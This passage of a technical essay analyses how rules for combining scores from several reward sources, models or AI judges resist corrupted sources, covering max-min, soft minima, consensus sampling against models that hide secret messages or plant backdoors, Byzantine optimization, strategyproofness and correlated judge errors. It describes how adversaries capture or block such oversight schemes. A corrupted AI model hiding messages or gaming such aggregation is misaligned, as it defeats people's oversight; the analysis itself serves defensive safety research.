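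The commenter also objected that a function whose scores were all far below the others would take up most of the AI's attention and resources. Setting every function to 0 at the status quo removes such a constant offset. But as the respondent conceded, some functions may be much harder than others to raise above 0, and the AI will spend more on those.

Suppose an AI uses max-min to divide 100 units of resources among five objectives. Four are honest and gain 1 point per unit, while a corrupted one gains only 0.01. Max-min keeps all five gains equal, so the corrupted objective takes about 96 units and each objective gains about 0.96 points. Without the corrupted objective, each honest one would have gained 25. This isn't capture as defined here, because every honest source still prefers the result to the default, but the adversary gets almost all the resources.

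### Softer vetoes

The discussion under the post also raised the idea of a soft minimum, which gives the lowest scores extra influence without ignoring the rest. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study one for combining reward models:

combined score = −β log(average of e^(−sᵢ/β))

The combined score is the mean when β is very large and becomes the minimum as β approaches zero. It comes from imagining an opponent who can shift probability toward the lower scores but incurs a penalty scaled by β.

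The formula limits how far corrupted sources can raise a plan's score, but not how far they can lower it. If m of the n sources are corrupted and give a plan enormous scores, their terms in the average shrink toward zero. A plan that every honest source scores a then rises to at most a + β log(n/(n − m)). With β at 1 point, four corrupted sources out of five can add only about 1.6 points. But a single score of L holds the combined score to at most L + β log n, so if scores are unlimited, one source can still block any plan.

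In the running example, with the default fixed at 5 and β at 3 points, one corrupted source can block the soft minimum and four can capture it. Capturing the second-lowest rule also takes four, but blocking it takes two, so the soft minimum is strictly worse here.

Hahami and colleagues recommend a simpler approximation for small panels, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. An adversary can lower a plan's final score under this rule by rating the plan very highly. Suppose four honest sources score a plan 7 and a corrupted one scores it 17. The mean rises to 9, but the variance is 20, so if the rule subtracts the full variance, the plan's final score is −11. The rule is better suited to honest reward models that disagree by chance than to sources an adversary controls.

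The weighted product that Demski mentioned as an alternative to averaging is another kind of soft veto, since a score slightly above 0 lowers a plan's total without ruling the plan out. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this rule ranks options exactly as a mean of the logarithms of their scores would. The threshold for a mean therefore carries over. Suppose scores run from a floor f to a ceiling c, all weights are equal, and honest sources score their favorite r times as high as the target. The corrupted sources give the target c and every rival f. The target wins if

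m·log(c/f) > (n − m)·log r.

This is the earlier condition for a mean with g = log r/log(c/f). If r is 7 and scores run from 1 to 10, capture takes more than 46% of the sources. Lowering the minimum score to 0.001 reduces that share to about 17%, so one source in five is enough. As the minimum approaches 0, so does the required share. A designer who uses a product without a protected default should choose the minimum score carefully.

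With a protected default, the designer can have the optimizer maximize the product of the sources' gains over that default, excluding any plan that gives some source no gain. As with max-min, one corrupted source can then block the optimizer, but only a fully corrupted panel can capture it. The product differs from max-min in that an inefficient objective takes fewer resources from the others. In the example with 100 units, each of the five objectives gets 20 units, however inefficient one of them is, so the honest objectives gain 20 points each, compared with 0.96 under max-min.

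This works only if the corrupted source's gains are proportional to its resources. An adversary who can set scores at will could reject every plan that gave it less than 90 units. Maximizing the product would then give the adversary 90 units and split the remaining 10 among the honest objectives, and max-min would do much the same. Under the second-lowest rule, the AI could ignore this single objection and give 25 units to each honest objective.

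### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a related method for AI models that generate text or images. It combines the probabilities that several models give to each possible response, not scores for how good the response is. The method looks for responses that several of the models could plausibly have produced.

The main concern is harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the response, such as a secret message that a model hides in an ordinary-looking image or a security flaw it plants in a long program. Judges who score only the finished product may be useless against these harms, however many of them are honest. But a model that hides a particular message usually gives its own output a much higher probability than other models do.

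The designer has n models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and chooses a maximum number of attempts, R. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks one of the n models at random and has that model generate a response.
2. It looks up the probability that each of the n models gives to this response.
3. It divides the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all n, and accepts the response with a probability equal to this ratio.
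4. If it rejects the response, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means giving no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give a response a probability of 1%, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm accepts it. If the corrupted model gives a response a probability of 30% and the others give it 0.01%, the ratio is about 0.001, so the algorithm almost always rejects it.

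In any one attempt, the chance that the algorithm generates a given response is the average of the n models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio cancels this average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't be more than the average over any s safe models. Adding this up over all unsafe responses and all R attempts gives the guarantee that the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If those models each produce something unsafe once in a million responses, ten attempts carry a risk of at most one in 100,000.

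This bound doesn't require a safe majority. It also doesn't require a definition of "unsafe", because it holds for every possible set of responses. Kalai and colleagues describe the result as if the safe models had written R responses and the adversary had only chosen which one to deliver, or none. That choice can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10.

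The algorithm abstains from answering with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the sum, over all possible responses, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give that response. To limit abstention, the designer needs the safe models to be a majority and to overlap. Their overlap, Δ, is the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that response. It is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if no response is possible under all of them.

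If s of the n models are safe and they form a majority, then fewer than s are corrupted. For any response, the s smallest probabilities therefore include at least one from a safe model, so the s-th smallest is at least as high as the lowest safe probability. Even if the other s − 1 are all zero, the average of the s smallest is at least 1/s of that lowest safe probability. Summing over responses gives Z ≥ Δ/s.

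With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. This bound is 35% after ten attempts and about 1% after 44, but with 44 attempts the risk bound is 44 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method improves on this tradeoff between abstention and worst-case risk.

The thresholds match those of the j-th lowest rule with a protected default. The risk bound protects against up to n − s corrupted models. If n − s + 1 are corrupted, fewer than s safe models remain, and the bound guarantees nothing. A group of s corrupted models can force abstention by giving zero probability to everything the honest models would write and to each other's responses. With fewer than s corrupted models, the s smallest probabilities always include one from an honest model, so the algorithm sometimes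 answers if the honest models overlap. The two thresholds, n − s + 1 and s, again add up to n + 1. When s is 1, as Kalai and colleagues note, the safety bound holds even if only one model is safe, but an adversary can force abstention.

One test of consensus sampling used images with hidden 20-digit card numbers. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would deliver a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never delivered one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 10% with three and none with four. The theory predicts roughly this pattern. The two ordinary sources were identical and the third gave their images no probability, so Z is 1/2, and the abstention rate should halve with each attempt, from 50% with one to about 6% with four. The test was deliberately easy, though,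 because the third source put all its probability on its own images, which made it simple to expose.

Real language models would probably overlap much less. Small differences in wording add up over a long answer, and earlier experiments found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. If overlap shrank by 1% with every word, it would be below 1% after 500 words. Overlap is easier when the answer is short, such as yes or no. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering every model toward a common style, for example by having large models give hints to a small trusted model that writes the response.

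Their guarantees also apply to one prompt at a time, so they don't cover harms that arise only over several interactions, such as a secret leaking a few bits per answer. If the supposedly safe models share a flaw, such as a jailbreak that works on all of them, their agreement is little evidence that an answer is safe. The method is better suited to hidden backdoors, because an adversary would have to plant the same one in more than n − s models.

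*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a method meant to remove the need to abstain. In its simulations, consensus sampling abstained about 72% of the time when a minority of the models was corrupted, and 83% when the corrupted models colluded. The proposed method records every rejected response. If all R attempts fail, it takes the recorded responses with the highest acceptance ratios, adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the models assign to each, and returns the response with the largest total. Those probabilities can come from corrupted models, which gives them a way to influence the output that they don't have under consensus sampling.

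The paper reports that the share of responses from safe models rose from 20% to 83%, and from 1% to 68% under collusion. This measure appears to count every abstention as a failure. If so, the share of all prompts answered by a corrupted model also rose, from about 8% to 17%, and from about 16% to 32% under collusion. Neither measure shows how many responses were harmful, since a corrupted model can write a harmless response.

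The paper's risk bound shows how always answering adds risk. The bound has the same R-times term as before, plus a term equal to the probability that all R attempts fail multiplied by the chance that the final step outputs something unsafe. This added term is tiny when the models overlap a great deal. When they barely overlap, almost every attempt fails, and the bound allows nearly any level of risk in the cases where consensus sampling would have given no answer.

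## Can any rule withstand half the sources or more?

With a protected default, max-min can be captured only by the whole panel, but a single source can block it. This tradeoff applies in some form to every rule, including rules that look for suspicious patterns across all the scores instead of combining them one option at a time.

### The mirror argument

Suppose ten sources score two plans, X and Y, and the designer has a fixed default worth 5. Five sources give X 10 and Y 0. The other five give Y 10 and X 0. These reports could come from either of two worlds:

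- The sources that favor X are honest, and the adversary controls the five that favor Y.
- The sources that favor Y are honest, and the adversary controls the five that favor X.

A rule that uses only the scores has to behave the same way in both worlds. If it picks X, the adversary has captured it in the second world, and if it picks Y, the adversary has captured it in the first. If it falls back on the default, the adversary has blocked it in both. If it tosses a coin between X and Y, the adversary has an even chance of capturing it in each world.

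The same reasoning covers uneven splits. Suppose a rule has a blocking threshold of b, so that b − 1 corrupted sources can't block it. Let b − 1 sources favor Y and the other n − b + 1 favor X. If the adversary controls the smaller camp, the rule has to pick X, the only good option. But the scores look the same if the adversary controls the larger camp, so the rule picks X then too, although every honest source considers it unacceptable. This means that n − b + 1 corrupted sources can capture the rule. If c is the capture threshold, then

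b + c ≤ n + 1.

When the honest sources agree about which options beat the default, the j-th lowest rules from max-min up to the median reach this limit exactly. No other rule can be harder both to block and to capture. Blocking never takes more corrupted sources than capture, so b can't exceed (n + 1)/2. Half of an even number of sources can therefore always block the optimizer, and if there is no default, they can capture it.

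In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant note that if half of a dataset is fake, the fake half may look just like the real half except for a shifted mean, so no one can tell from the data which half is real. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), Liu, Gupta and Vaidya prove that if half or more of the participants may be faulty, no deterministic method can guarantee an answer within any fixed distance of the one that is best for the honest participants.

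Voting researchers have studied the tradeoff with the status quo as the default. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules for online communities that may contain fake voters. A rule is *safe* if fake voters can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine ones, and *live* if genuine voters can change it against the will of the fake ones. Safety corresponds roughly to resisting capture, and liveness to resisting blocking. An example in *Safe Voting* (2020) has three genuine voters, two fake ones and a rule that requires more than 90% of the vote for any change. The fake voters can't force a change, but they can block one. Outvoting them would take at least 19 genuine voters.

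In this work, a rule can be both safe and live only if fewer than a third of the voters are fake. The limit is lower than one half because genuine voters may disagree, and a change must have the support of most of them. Suppose m of n voters are fake. For safety, the rule must require more than m + (n − m)/2 votes, so that a change can't pass without most of the genuine voters even if every fake voter supports it. For liveness, the n − m genuine voters must be able to supply that many votes alone. Both conditions can be met only if m is less than n/3.

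### Why a corrupted minority already matters

An adversary with fewer than half the sources can't create a perfect mirror image, but it can still keep a rule from finding the *honest optimum*, the option with the highest total score from the honest sources. In *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya (2015) studied a network of agents that must agree on a single number, where each agent wants to minimize its own bowl-shaped cost function. They proved that no algorithm can always find the honest optimum if even one agent may be faulty.

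An example with five sources and two plans shows the difficulty:

| Plan | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If source 5 is corrupted, the honest sources give A a total of 21 points and B 19, so A is the honest optimum. If source 1 is corrupted, the honest total is 16 for A and 20 for B, so B is the optimum. Even a designer who knows that exactly one source is corrupted can't tell whether source 1 has an unusually strong preference or is exaggerating.

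Su and Vaidya guarantee something weaker. Their algorithm finds a number that minimizes some weighted sum of the honest agents' cost functions. If there are h honest agents and the algorithm allows for f faulty ones, at least h − f of the honest agents get a weight above a fixed minimum, and no algorithm can guarantee more. With 80 honest agents and 20 faulty ones, up to 20 honest agents might have no influence. Like a trimmed mean, the algorithm discards extremes. At each point, it drops the f steepest upward slopes and the f steepest downward slopes, and it picks a point where the remaining slopes cancel out.

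This method needs more than two-thirds of the agents to be honest, because they have to reach agreement among themselves. A designer who collects all the scores on a trusted computer needs only an honest majority.

### When the honest optimum is recoverable

Gupta and Vaidya (2020) prove in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that, for smooth bowl-shaped costs, a rule can always find the honest optimum if and only if the sources have *2f-redundancy*, where f is the largest number of corrupted sources that the designer wants to withstand. The sources have this property if, when all n of them report honestly, every group of n − 2f has the same best option as any group of n − f that contains it.

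The table fails the condition. With five sources and f = 1, the groups to check have three members. If source 5 is the corrupted one, A scores higher across the four honest sources combined, but B scores higher across sources 2, 3 and 4, by 15 points to 12.

For a finite list of options without ties, the proof that redundancy is necessary takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose n − f honest sources together prefer A, but some n − 2f of them together prefer B.
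2. The adversary controls the f remaining sources and has them report a preference for B.
3. The same reports could come from a world where those f sources are honest and the adversary instead controls the f honest sources outside the smaller group.
4. The honest optimum is A in the first world and B in the second, so any rule is wrong in one of them.

This is the mirror argument with n − 2f sources that are honest in both worlds.

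To show that redundancy is also sufficient, Gupta and Vaidya describe a rule that works whenever redundancy holds. It searches for a group of n − f sources in which every subgroup of n − 2f has the same best option, and picks that option. At least one such group exists, because the honest sources form one. Any group the rule finds contains at most f corrupted sources and therefore at least n − 2f honest ones. By redundancy, the best option for those honest sources is the honest optimum, so that is the option the rule picks.

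The running example has enough redundancy for f = 2, because the subgroups then have only one member each and every honest source ranks the good plan first. Here the rule selects the plan that three sources rank first. It selects the good plan despite two corrupted sources, which were enough to make the mean fail.

Redundancy is a demanding condition, though. For smooth bowl-shaped costs, it requires an option that is every honest source's favorite. This is because the slopes of the cost functions in any group of n − 2f sources add up to zero at the shared optimum. If two groups differ in only one member, the two members that differ must therefore have the same slope. This holds for every pair, so all the slopes are equal, and since they add up to zero, each is zero. With a finite list of options, the sources can disagree to some extent. If four of five sources prefer A by 3 points and the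 fifth prefers B by 1, every group of three still prefers A overall.

The search is also impractical for large panels. With 100 sources and f = 20, there are more than 10²⁰ groups of 80 to consider.

### Approximate answers

Real sources contain noise, so their best options rarely match exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore relax the condition for options that are points in space, such as machine settings. They require only that the best points of the larger and smaller groups lie within a distance δ of each other. No deterministic method can guarantee an answer within δ of the honest optimum unless this condition holds. When it holds, a subgroup search can guarantee one within 2δ.

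The guarantee concerns the distance between options, not their scores. It is useful if nearby settings have similar effects, but of little use for a list of unrelated plans.

Faster methods give weaker guarantees. Liu and colleagues analyze one that starts with some option and improves it step by step. At each step, every source reports an arrow that gives the direction and steepness of its preferred change, and the method discards the f longest arrows and adds up the rest. Its guarantee depends on r, the ratio of the greatest curvature of any honest cost function to the least curvature of the honest functions' average. The corrupted fraction must be less than 1/(1 + 2r), and r is at least 1, so the guarantee never holds when a third or more of the sources are corrupted. With 10 corrupted sources out of 100 and r = 1, it limits the error to about 57δ.

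Disagreement among honest participants can lower the limit for every method, including slow ones. In machine learning, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) measures this disagreement by the distance between each honest participant's arrow and the average of their arrows. It assumes that the mean squared distance is at most G² plus B² times the squared length of the average arrow, where G and B are constants. The breakdown point is then 1/(2 + B²), which is one half if B is 0, a third if B is 1 and a sixth if B is 2. Experiments confirmed that the breakdown point can be much lower than one half.

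Gupta and Vaidya also offer a guarantee that needs no redundancy, which they call *weak resilience*. If costs are never negative and fewer than half the sources are corrupted, the rule picks an option whose total cost, leaving out at most f honest sources, is no higher for the remaining honest sources than the lowest total all the honest sources could achieve together. The rule examines every group of n − f sources, finds the group whose best option has the lowest total cost, and picks that option. The group's total is no higher than the lowest total for all the honest sources, and leaving out its corrupted members can't raise it because their costs aren't negative.

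This guarantee may not be worth much. Suppose we subtract each score in the table from 10 to get a cost. The lowest-cost group is source 1 and any three others, with a total of 19 for A, so the rule picks A. If source 1 is corrupted, all four honest sources prefer B, which costs them 20 in total. But A costs any three of them 18 in total, so the guarantee still holds.

Gupta and Vaidya suggest first subtracting the minimum value of each source's objective, so that each source's best option has a value of 0. The rule then picks B. This version also finds the honest sources' exact optimum whenever the sources have 2f-redundancy. But if source 1 was honest, the rule has ignored the only source with a strong preference.

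### Adversarial forecasters

Sources that answer a factual question have more in common than sources with different values, because the question has a right answer. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) consider n experts who each answer yes or no to the same question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Truthful experts are equally accurate, but they may make the same mistakes. The k adversarial experts know the truth, see everyone's answers and can collude. The designer combines the answers into a forecast between 0 and 1.

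Under L1 loss, the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Guo and Kong define the designer's *regret* as the designer's expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the truthful answers and knows how they relate to the truth. They prove that when the share of adversaries is below a certain limit, a trimmed mean minimizes the worst possible regret. With k adversaries, this rule discards k yes answers and k no answers, then forecasts the share of yes answers among the rest. If 70 of 100 experts say yes and 20 are adversaries, 50 of the 60 remaining answers are yes, so the forecast is about 83%.

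If rain and no rain are equally likely beforehand and truthful experts are right with probability q in either case, Guo and Kong's limit simplifies to 1 − 1/(2q). This is also the share of corrupted sources that a majority vote can withstand when a fraction q of the honest sources prefers the good plan. At the limit, correct answers from truthful experts make up exactly half of all answers.

For experts who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5% adversaries. The worst-case regret rises from 0.2 with no adversaries to about 0.27 with 20% adversaries, and to 0.5 at the limit. A designer who ignores the experts and always forecasts rain would also have an expected loss of 0.5. Guo and Kong find that above the limit, the best forecast is the same whatever the experts say. For experts who are right only 60% of the time, the limit is a sixth of the panel.

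The best rule changes with the penalty. Under L2 loss, which squares the difference, the best forecast discards answers in a similar way but stays further from 0 and 1. To make this forecast, the designer also has to know how likely rain was beforehand and how accurate the experts are. A designer who knows none of this can do no better than forecast 50% every time.

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, adding adversaries that always gave the opposite of the majority's answer. The rule that discards k answers on each side and follows a random remaining classifier was right about 96% of the time, roughly as often as a majority vote. Following a random classifier without discarding any answers did poorly, especially with more adversaries.

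### Sources that want their own way

A human labeler who lies usually wants a particular outcome rather than damage for its own sake. A rule is *strategyproof* if no one can get an outcome they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. A strategyproof rule can still be easy to capture. If the optimizer always obeys source 1, nobody has a reason to lie, but an adversary can capture it by corrupting source 1 alone.

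The exaggerating labeler in the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues can do great damage to a method that maximizes everyone's total estimated reward. Suppose eleven labelers each report how much they value three features of an AI's response, and no labeler's weight can exceed 10. Ten of them give a weight of 1 to the first feature only, and the eleventh gives a weight of 1 to the second only. Nobody cares about the third.

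| Response | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | True total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 |

If everyone reports honestly, the method picks A. The eleventh labeler gets nothing from A, so they claim to give the third feature a weight of 10 and the others none. The method now gives B 9.95 points and picks it, although B's true value is about 1% of A's. Other numbers can make the loss arbitrarily close to total.

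The attack works because the ten honest labelers use only a tenth of the scale, so one exaggerated report can outweigh them all.

Max-min can also be manipulated this way. In another of their examples, one labeler values response A at 0.5 and B at 0.75, while a second labeler values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. Max-min picks A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike one of A's features so much that A is worth 0, A's lowest score falls to 0 and the optimizer switches to B.

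### The price of strategyproofness

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, a result in voting theory from the 1970s, covers rules that don't use chance, can elect at least three different options and let voters have any preferences. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can gain by lying, it must be a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favorite.

This theorem is the basis for the limit of 1/k that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove for strategyproof methods with k labelers, which means a loss of at least (k − 1)/k of the best possible reward in the worst case. They treat each response as an election candidate and each labeler as a voter. Each labeler values their favorite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof method then has two possibilities:

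- It may be a dictatorship. If the dictator's favorite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite, the method picks a response with a total value of about 1 when another has a total of almost k.
- It may only ever pick from two fixed responses. If everyone considers both nearly worthless, the method loses almost everything.

Adding chance doesn't help. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance is a random mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of five labelers has a different favorite worth 1, and all five value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total value of 4.95. A rule that picks a random labeler's favorite gets a total of about 1, which is about 80% less. Rules limited to two fixed options will probably miss the compromise if there are many responses.

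Restricting which preferences people can have avoids this problem. Suppose three people want the temperature of a room to be 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal. The median is 20. The person who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30, since the median stays at 20, and asking for less than 20 would lower it. With preferences like these, the median is strategyproof without being a dictatorship.

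The pessimistic median that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose applies this idea to each feature separately, which is why they assume that the AI can set every feature's average level independently. If the median weight of a feature is positive, the AI provides as much of the feature as possible, and if it is negative, as little as possible. A labeler who wants more of a feature gains nothing by reporting a lower weight. Reporting a higher one doesn't help either, because the median either stays on the same side of zero or was already positive.

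This makes the method exactly strategyproof when it has the exact weights that labelers report. In practice, it has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, and an estimation error can push a median across zero. A labeler might then gain by lying, but the most they can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons per labeler. Those comparisons have to cover every kind of behavior the AI might adopt, because a lie could lead it to any of them.

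The method's loss of average reward also shrinks with more data, but only if N, the number of comparisons from each labeler, grows quickly. One part of the bound falls as 1/√k, where k is the number of labelers, because the median of many similar labelers is close to their mean. Another part is proportional to k/√N, so doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part the same.

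### What a few trusted checks can do

The mirror argument assumes that the designer knows only the scores. A designer who can't assume that most sources are honest can rely on a small amount of trusted information instead.

Charikar and colleagues study *list-decodable learning*, which can return a short list of answers with at least one guaranteed to be accurate, even when most of the data are bad. In the simplest case for objectives, the designer only needs to count. Suppose at least 20 of 100 sources are honest and have the same favorite option. The designer lists every option that at least 20 sources rank first. This list has at most five options and includes the honest favorite. An adversary who controls the other 80 sources can add up to four decoys but can't remove the honest favorite. More generally, if a share α of the sources is honest, the list has at most 1/α entries.

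Estimates are harder, because real data points don't match exactly. Charikar and colleagues assume that the real data have limited spread in every direction. Bad data that resemble the real data can then bias the answer only slightly, and bad data that differ a lot form separate clusters, each of which can have an entry on the list. If the variance of the real data is at most σ² in any direction, the best estimate of the mean on the list is within about σ/√α of the truth, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10% real data, that is roughly 3σ.

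The designer can then use trusted information to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this *semi-verified learning*. They expect that about log(L) verified data points are enough to choose among L candidates, so a long list would need only a few more than a short one. This takes far less trusted information than finding the answer without the untrusted sources. In the example with 100 sources, a trusted reviewer has to examine at most five plans, even if the optimizer started with a million.

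The limit b + c ≤ n + 1 doesn't apply here, because the reviewer's judgment isn't part of the scores. If the reviewer always recognizes the honest favorite, 80 corrupted sources out of 100 can neither capture nor block the optimizer. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, a majority of three independent reviewers is right about 97% of the time. But the adversary chooses the decoys and can look for plans that fool every reviewer, so the true figure may be far lower.

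If every estimate on a list is rough, using trusted checks to pick one still gives a rough answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms didn't guarantee that any entry on their lists was very close to the truth. A rough estimate may be good enough to reject a disastrous plan but not to choose between two similar ones.

### Honest minorities

Short lists and trusted checks work best when all the honest sources have similar objectives. If they don't, the designer again has trouble telling an honest minority from a corrupted one.

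*Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) describes this problem for language models that learn from many separate groups of people. A community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions might send a model the same updates as an attacker spreading medical misinformation. Jiang and colleagues write that "no existing method handles this."

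They suggest comparing every update with those from a small set of trusted participants and discarding any that differ too much. This makes attacks harder but doesn't solve the problem, as they acknowledge. If the trusted participants all belong to the majority, the filter will discard an honest minority's updates along with the attacker's. They also suggest testing each group's preferences on questions where the safe answer is already known. Like checking labelers against known answers, this misses anyone who lies about only one topic.

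A list treats minorities better than a filter does, because it can keep a minority's favorite option alongside the majority's if the minority is large enough. With a cutoff of 20 sources, the favorite of 15 honest sources wouldn't make the list. Lowering the cutoff to 15 would include it, but the list could then grow to six options, and the adversary could add another decoy. The trusted reviewer would then have to choose between honest groups that want different things, and knowing which sources are honest wouldn't settle that choice.

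## Do harder search and shared errors lower the number?

Most of the capture thresholds so far assume that honest sources never approve a harmful plan. Real sources make mistakes, and each honest source that wrongly approves a plan is one fewer that the adversary has to corrupt. An optimizer that examines many options is likely to find some that enough honest sources wrongly approve.

### Nine sources and a long search

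Suppose nine sources each approve or reject every option, and an option passes if at least five approve it. This is a yes-or-no version of the median with a protected default. If honest sources make no mistakes, capturing the vote takes five corrupted sources. Now suppose each honest source has a 5% chance of wrongly approving any given bad option, independently of the other sources.

If the adversary controls m sources and has them approve every bad option, a bad option needs 5 − m more approvals from the 9 − m honest sources. With m = 2, at least three of the seven honest sources must wrongly approve it. There are 35 ways to choose three of seven, so the chance of exactly three mistakes is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.356%. Including four or more mistakes raises the chance to 0.376%, about 1 in 270.

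If a bad option passes with probability q, the optimizer examines 1/q bad options on average to find one that passes, and the chance that at least one of K bad options passes is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. This assumes that mistakes about different options are also independent.

| Corrupted sources | Honest mistakes needed | Chance that a bad option passes | Bad options examined for a 50% chance that one passes | For a 95% chance |
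|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 in 30,000 | 21,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 2,700 | 1,900 | 8,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 270 | 180 | 800 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 31 | 21 | 90 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | Certain | 1 | 1 |

Each of the first three corrupted sources reduces the search needed for capture by a factor of about ten. An adversary who needs five corrupted sources to capture an optimizer that examines one option needs only two if the optimizer examines 1,000 bad options, and none if the optimizer examines 100,000.

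A bad option that passes still has to compete with good ones. Suppose the optimizer examines options in random order and takes the first that passes. One option in 1,000 is good, honest sources wrongly reject good options 5% of the time, and corrupted sources always reject them. If good options pass with probability r, the chance that the optimizer ends up with a bad one is

0.999q/(0.999q + 0.001r).

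This is about 3% with no corrupted sources, 27% with one, 79% with two and 97% with three. The result doesn't depend on how long the optimizer can search. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same limit for AI systems that generate solutions until one passes a set of tests. Generating more solutions doesn't make the tests less likely to accept a wrong one, so their error rate limits accuracy regardless of computing power. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

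A designer can compensate by requiring more approvals. With two corrupted sources, requiring seven of nine approvals instead of five lowers the chance that a bad option passes from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 166,000. However, three corrupted sources can then block every good option. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and accepts one only if all 16 judgments by its AI verifiers are favorable. In a test on 300 proofs, requiring only 14 favorable judgments raised the share of wrong proofs that passed from about 1% to 17%. The system is strict because a wrongly accepted proof ends the search for that problem.

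### How many judges a panel is worth

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that honest sources make mistakes independently. If two sources wrongly approve bad options with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both approve the same bad option with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show. With error rates of 5%, this is 0.25% if the errors are independent and 2.15% if ρ is 0.4, almost nine times as high.

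A common way to summarize correlation in a larger panel is the *effective number of judges*. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²)/J² = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

An average of N independent judges would have a variance of σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives

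N = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With J = 9 and ρ = 0.4, N is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. N can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, no matter how many judges the designer adds. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes the average of raw errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

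The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

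Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 on two similar datasets and on a test of choosing the better of two AI responses. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure on the original pairs to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, except for one unstable method that recovered more on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another. People also make correlated errors, but fewer of them. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

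Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

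### Options that fool everyone

The effective number describes how much an average varies, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn against reading it as the number of judges that could replace the panel. For an optimizer, the important factor is how errors cluster on particular options, and panels with the same average correlation can differ greatly in that clustering.

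Two simple models show how much. Both keep the nine sources, the 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.4 between any two honest sources:

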